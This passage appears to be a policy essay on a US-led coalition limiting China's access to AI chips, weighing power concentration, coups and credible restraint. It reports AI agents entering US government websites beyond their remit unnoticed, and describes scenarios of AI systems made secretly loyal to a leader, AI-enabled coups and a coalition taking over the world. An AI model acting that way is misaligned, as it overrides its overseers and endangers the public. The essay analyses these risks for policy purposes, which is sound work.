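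Beijing would plausibly refuse to sign a treaty that kept it in second place. Its commerce ministry's spokesperson offered to work with other countries on the spread of AI and the risk of losing control of it, but through dialogue on equal terms. Chinese leaders may be willing to live with models a year or two behind America's, as some observers believe, but that doesn't mean they would agree to stay behind permanently.

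The threat of tighter controls has a fair chance of working while Chinese laboratories still train on foreign chips, but it will weaken as Huawei's chips improve. The rare earth dispute is an encouraging precedent because two sets of damaging controls led to an agreement within weeks. But that agreement mostly restored the previous situation, and China had made a threat of its own. The United States has already begun selling H200s to China, so it cannot offer that concession again in exchange for limits on AI.

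A threat is useful in bargaining only if the other side can do something to avoid it. The restriction as Carnegie or Aschenbrenner describes it would exclude China whatever China did, at least until the United States had clearly won. Beijing would then have nothing to gain by agreeing to limits, and its best time for sabotage would be before the United States won. Congress could create a similar problem by writing chip controls into law. A president would find it harder to trade the controls away for soybean purchases, but also harder to lift them in return for a verified limit on frontier training.

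The same chip controls could support a deal if Washington said in advance when it would lift them. It might offer to relax them in stages as China opened its data centres to inspection, and accept inspection of American ones in return. Among the plans for a coalition, Belfield's comes closest to this, because China could regain access to chips by meeting an international standard. But his plan would also let the coalition's own project keep the best chips once it was going well, which Chinese negotiators would surely question.

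## Could the United States and its allies be trusted with the advantage?

China and others doubt what Washington would do with a large lead. If the restriction worked, a few governments and companies would hold the most powerful technology in the world, and everyone else would have to hope that they behaved well. Critics object that this would only replace the danger of many actors having the technology with the danger of a few controlling it.

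The objection rests on three separate fears: that the coalition would dominate other states, that a government or company inside it would use AI to seize power at home, and that its developers would lose control of their systems. Measures against one of these may do nothing about the others. For example, a president who respected Brazil's sovereignty could still ignore Congress, and an honest government could still rely on a laboratory that lost control of its models.

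American developers could lose control of their systems with or without the restriction. But the restriction would let the coalition decide on everyone's behalf how much risk to take. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a catastrophic failure of control would harm members and non-members alike. The coalition's leading companies have already had failures on a small scale. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator months earlier. The company did not notice the intrusion at the time.

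### How AI could make a coup easier

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes three ways that AI could help someone seize power without their cooperation in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, and they would then build the same loyalty into their successors. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Coup plotters might need only a fraction of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

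In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace human soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. The pressure to deploy quickly is enough to create an opportunity for a coup, even if nobody is planning one when the army orders the robots. Competition with China would create that pressure.

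Competing laboratories offer some protection against hidden loyalties in AI models, because they have the expertise to find one in a rival's model and a motive to expose it. The restriction would remove some of these competitors, and fewer still would remain if the coalition also merged its own developers.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how merging the Western developers into a single project, as Aschenbrenner expects, would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

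Merging the Western AI companies into a single project would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit could be small if governments would otherwise have regulated the companies well. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect of a single American project on the race with China is unclear. Pooling all the chips would speed up the work and could lengthen the American lead. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow it down, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop just before building transformative AI.

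A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Forethought thinks merging projects would be more likely to keep the model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources to keep trying. The US government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

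The analysis is clearest on power. A single project would have no Western competitor to expose its misconduct or force it to sell its best systems, and it would work closely with one president. A law could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it would do so only as long as the policy lasted, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Mainly for this reason, Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad".

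The paper states this view with little confidence and puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought that risk much higher, and doubted that governments could regulate competing companies, might reasonably prefer a single project.

The restriction doesn't require a merger, so only part of this analysis applies to it. The warning about China applies almost completely, because China would be reacting to its exclusion, however many American companies there were. The security argument applies less well, since every additional member brings more buildings and people to protect. Companies would still compete, which would preserve much of the protection against an ambitious chief executive.

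Having several companies offers much less protection against an ambitious president if they all answer to the same government. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed that one official in Washington can decide overnight who may use a frontier model. Even in a coalition with seven member states and three competing developers, only one government might be able to give those developers orders.

Forethought suggests a rule that could help. The leading project would have to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. (Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more processing.) If the buyers included projects in Britain and Japan, those countries would have nearly current systems that the United States couldn't switch off. But there would also be more places to steal the weights from.

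### Ruling the world without having planned to

A coalition could come to dominate other states even if none of its leaders set out to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide what rules it follows and who may change them, and the obvious choice is to give the project's own board that authority. If the system then improves itself quickly, the board soon controls something that could automate most of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board would then decide what happens to the world, including whether to hand power back.

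The restriction makes this easier to imagine, because it would already commit the coalition to stopping others from developing the technology. The coalition would start with export licences. If those failed and it had the means to disable a foreign data centre remotely, it could do so and still see itself as enforcing the original policy.

This scenario requires progress to be fast, sustained and concentrated in one place, and the note treats all three as uncertain. It ranks a private company as the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own state could see what was happening and step in. A single country is harder to stop, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. A coalition is harder still to stop, because it would have more military power and could contain the whole chip supply chain. So although including allies protects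 against a takeover by one member's leader, it leaves the rest of the world less able to stop the coalition.

The note nevertheless prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country or a coalition of all countries. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join such a project, the figure was 31%, which is lower but still worrying. The note also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds far more diversity of views than going from a hundred million to eight billion. This argument would not reassure people who are left out, such as voters in India.

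Within the coalition, the note favours giving countries different numbers of votes and keeping those numbers fixed. With one vote per country, each person in about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much influence as each American. Allocating votes by population would reward whichever country's population grew fastest, perhaps through the creation of digital citizens. The arrangement would also expire after some years, so that members could negotiate a better one with AI's help. Belfield's partnership doesn't meet this standard, because the United States would probably make the decisions.

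The precedent for the expiry date is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, whose members began with an interim agreement in 1964 and later replaced it. But the United States still needed other countries despite its head start in satellites. A country with superintelligence might see no reason to renegotiate.

### Can a much stronger state promise restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could credibly promise adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. They identify two difficulties. The promise has to hold after the United States has become far more powerful, when penalties that look large now may seem trivial. The people who made it may also have left office or changed their minds by then.

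A simplified version of the model shows why ordinary reassurances fail. Suppose that dominating the world is worth 100 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 60 in a preventive war. If the aggressive government would lose 20 in reputation by breaking a promise not to dominate, it still gains 80 by breaking it. It keeps the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain.

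Spending money in advance to prove good intentions works even less well. A restrained government would pay up to 60 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 160, because it would also dominate the world afterwards. A rival that sees Washington pay therefore learns nothing about which kind of government it faces.

Patell and Guest's more promising ideas raise the penalty or remove the option of attacking:

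- **Escrow.** The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. If it tramples another state, the host seizes or destroys them.
- **Active shields.** Weapons contain locks that let them fire only in response to an attack.
- **Automatic degradation.** A mechanism disables American data centres, weapons or financial systems if it detects an American first strike.
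- **Limits built into AI.** Models lack the abilities needed for trampling, or refuse to use them for it.

Escrow would expose the United States to the risk Aschenbrenner fears from data centres in the Gulf, because a host able to punish American aggression could also use its control of the chips to extract concessions. The United States would be more comfortable with Canada as the host, but Beijing might doubt that a close ally would ever destroy American chips. An aggressive United States might also retake the chips by force.

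The locks and automatic switches work only if neither side can fool their sensors. An American government planning an attack might fake a foreign one to unlock its weapons, while a rival might try to hide a real attack to keep them locked. Simpler rules are safer because they require less sensing. For example, a missile that disables itself over a particular country needs to detect only its own location. But the other side would still need to be sure that the United States had no second arsenal without locks.

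Building limits into AI is harder. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to check every known system and make sure there were no hidden ones. A model doing ordinary research might invent something people could use as a weapon, or build a successor without the limits. Patell and Guest consider making each generation pass its limits on to the next, but this could leave people unable to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

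Some weaker measures are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike. The law would need to cover attacks by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. A 2014 bill would have missed such attacks because it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

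Patell and Guest don't think such measures would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and use it. Real governments are less certain, so partial reassurance might stop them from attacking. The promise also only has to last until they catch up.

That is a reasonable hope for relations with China, but it offers less to weaker excluded states. Patell and Guest justify restraint on the grounds that it lowers the United States' risk of a preventive war with a strong adversary. Brazil poses no such risk, so Washington would have little reason to accept limits to reassure it. Their proposal also covers only threats to a state's survival, while most excluded states are much more likely to face milder pressure, such as a threat to cut off their AI services during a trade dispute.

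### Safeguards inside the developers

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safeguards for a project run by the US government. The table adapts them to a coalition with several developers.

| Safeguard | In the original plan | In a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report dangerous abilities promptly and have protected ways to dissent | Reports should also reach allied governments |
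| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer halts need senior approval | Every developer needs the same rules |
| Expert board | Congress gives a civilian board power to refuse training runs and uses of AI | Members need a joint board or matching national ones |
| Audit | Separate teams check safety work and estimate the risk | Each developer needs both |
| Crisis planning | An office tracks rivals and prepares for theft, threats of war and an internal coup | Members should plan together |
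| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Members could share the work, even with China |
| Automated research | The board limits how much authority AI has and how far it speeds up research | Every developer needs the same limits |

Most of these address loss of control, and most would work at several companies. The main exception is pauses, since Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a single project can set one stopping point without worrying that a competitor will ignore it. With several developers, coalition governments would have to impose the same stopping points on all of them.

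The limit on automated research matters most here, because the coalition would be reserving automated research for itself. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore cap the speedup. She would also require developers to convince the board that a model was safe before each new stage of its training or use. She doubts that anyone can yet make such a case for very advanced models, so she expects long pauses. A coalition only three to seven months ahead of China could not pause many times without losing its lead.

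Her paper leaves the concentration of power outside its scope, but it calls for plans against a coup by people inside the project, including shutting systems down or sending in the military. Those plans would be of little use against a coup led by a president who commanded the military. Forethought's recommendations on coups cover some of what her paper leaves out. Under them, governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and have auditors search models for secret loyalties.

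American practice in late 2026 fell far short of this. At the White House in September, AI executives signed a commitment they called "morally binding". According to Görgen, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anybody. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Washington's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October, where it commissioned a report on AI risks and ordered work on an incident-reporting system.

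### Enforcing the rules on the strongest member

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recognises that democracies could misuse AI and doubts that existing political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his rule that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He names four tools of oppression: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. The last would be especially hard to police, since every government will want good advice.

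Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. The United States, which would lead the coalition, does not yet meet that standard. Under his proposals, courts might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and people facing a lawsuit or penalty from the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Congress would also stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data from companies and analysing it in bulk, which Amodei says current law allows.

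Yet each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and Amodei doesn't say who would enforce the standard. The coalition could deny chips to a small member that broke the rules. It would have far less power over the United States, which hosts most of the computing and nearly all the leading developers. The Netherlands could stop servicing chipmaking machines and Japan could withhold materials, which would hurt future chip production. But existing American data centres would keep running, and a government seizing power might need them for only a few months.

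Experience with much weaker states suggests that allies would struggle to restrain the United States. In 2018 the European Parliament began a procedure that could have led to Hungary losing its EU voting rights over threats to the rule of law, but the other governments did not suspend them. The EU later gained some influence by freezing billions of euros meant for Hungary, but no ally pays the United States a subsidy that it could freeze.

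American courts, legislators, voters and company employees would therefore have to do most of the enforcing. Amodei's domestic proposals would give them better tools, and Congress could adopt the proposals without waiting for a coalition. If Congress made them law before the government had automated much of its workforce, a president who wanted to break those laws would still need many people's help.

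### Would an authoritarian lead be worse?

Supporters of the restriction reply that somebody will build these systems and that the realistic alternatives are worse. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for its use, so elected governments should lead. China's leaders already face few checks, so they could use AI to stop depending on human enforcers without staging a coup. Unrestricted development would give the same tools to many governments and dangerous weapons to groups that voters could not remove.

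The comparison with China is persuasive, but it doesn't make the danger at home small. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. In his two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies, or an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company.

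Torges gives the autocracy's route a 2% to 10% chance, and adds the midpoints of his ranges to get a total of 23%. If the restriction closed that route and changed nothing else, the total would fall to about 17%. If it also raised the combined chance of the other routes by more than six percentage points, by tying a few companies closely to one government, it would do more harm than good. His figures are mostly gut estimates, but they show how both sides could be right about the danger they emphasise.

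The supporters' reply assumes that democracies would remain democratic while they gained this power. One reason to doubt this comes from a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. As *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises it, democracy is a bargain between the owners of capital and the workers they need. If AI did most of the work, the owners would need the workers less. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* goes further, arguing that superintelligence will bring totalitarianism unless people find a way to prevent it, even if the AI does what its makers intend. That is too confident, since nobody has seen a democracy in this position, but the same lack of experience is a reason not to assume that American institutions would hold.

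Supporters of the restriction forecast that AI will become powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why the United States should expect to keep control of AI that powerful. Supporters would answer that a lead gives it time for safety work.

The reply also justifies excluding China much better than it justifies excluding India or Brazil, which hold competitive elections. If any democracy might fail, it could be safer for several to have the technology. Suppose each has a 10% chance of falling to an authoritarian leader. If only one has advanced AI, there is a 10% chance that such a leader controls all of it. If three have it and their risks are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one falls, but only a 0.1% chance that all three do. Three would be safer, provided that the survivors didn't depend on the one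 that fell.
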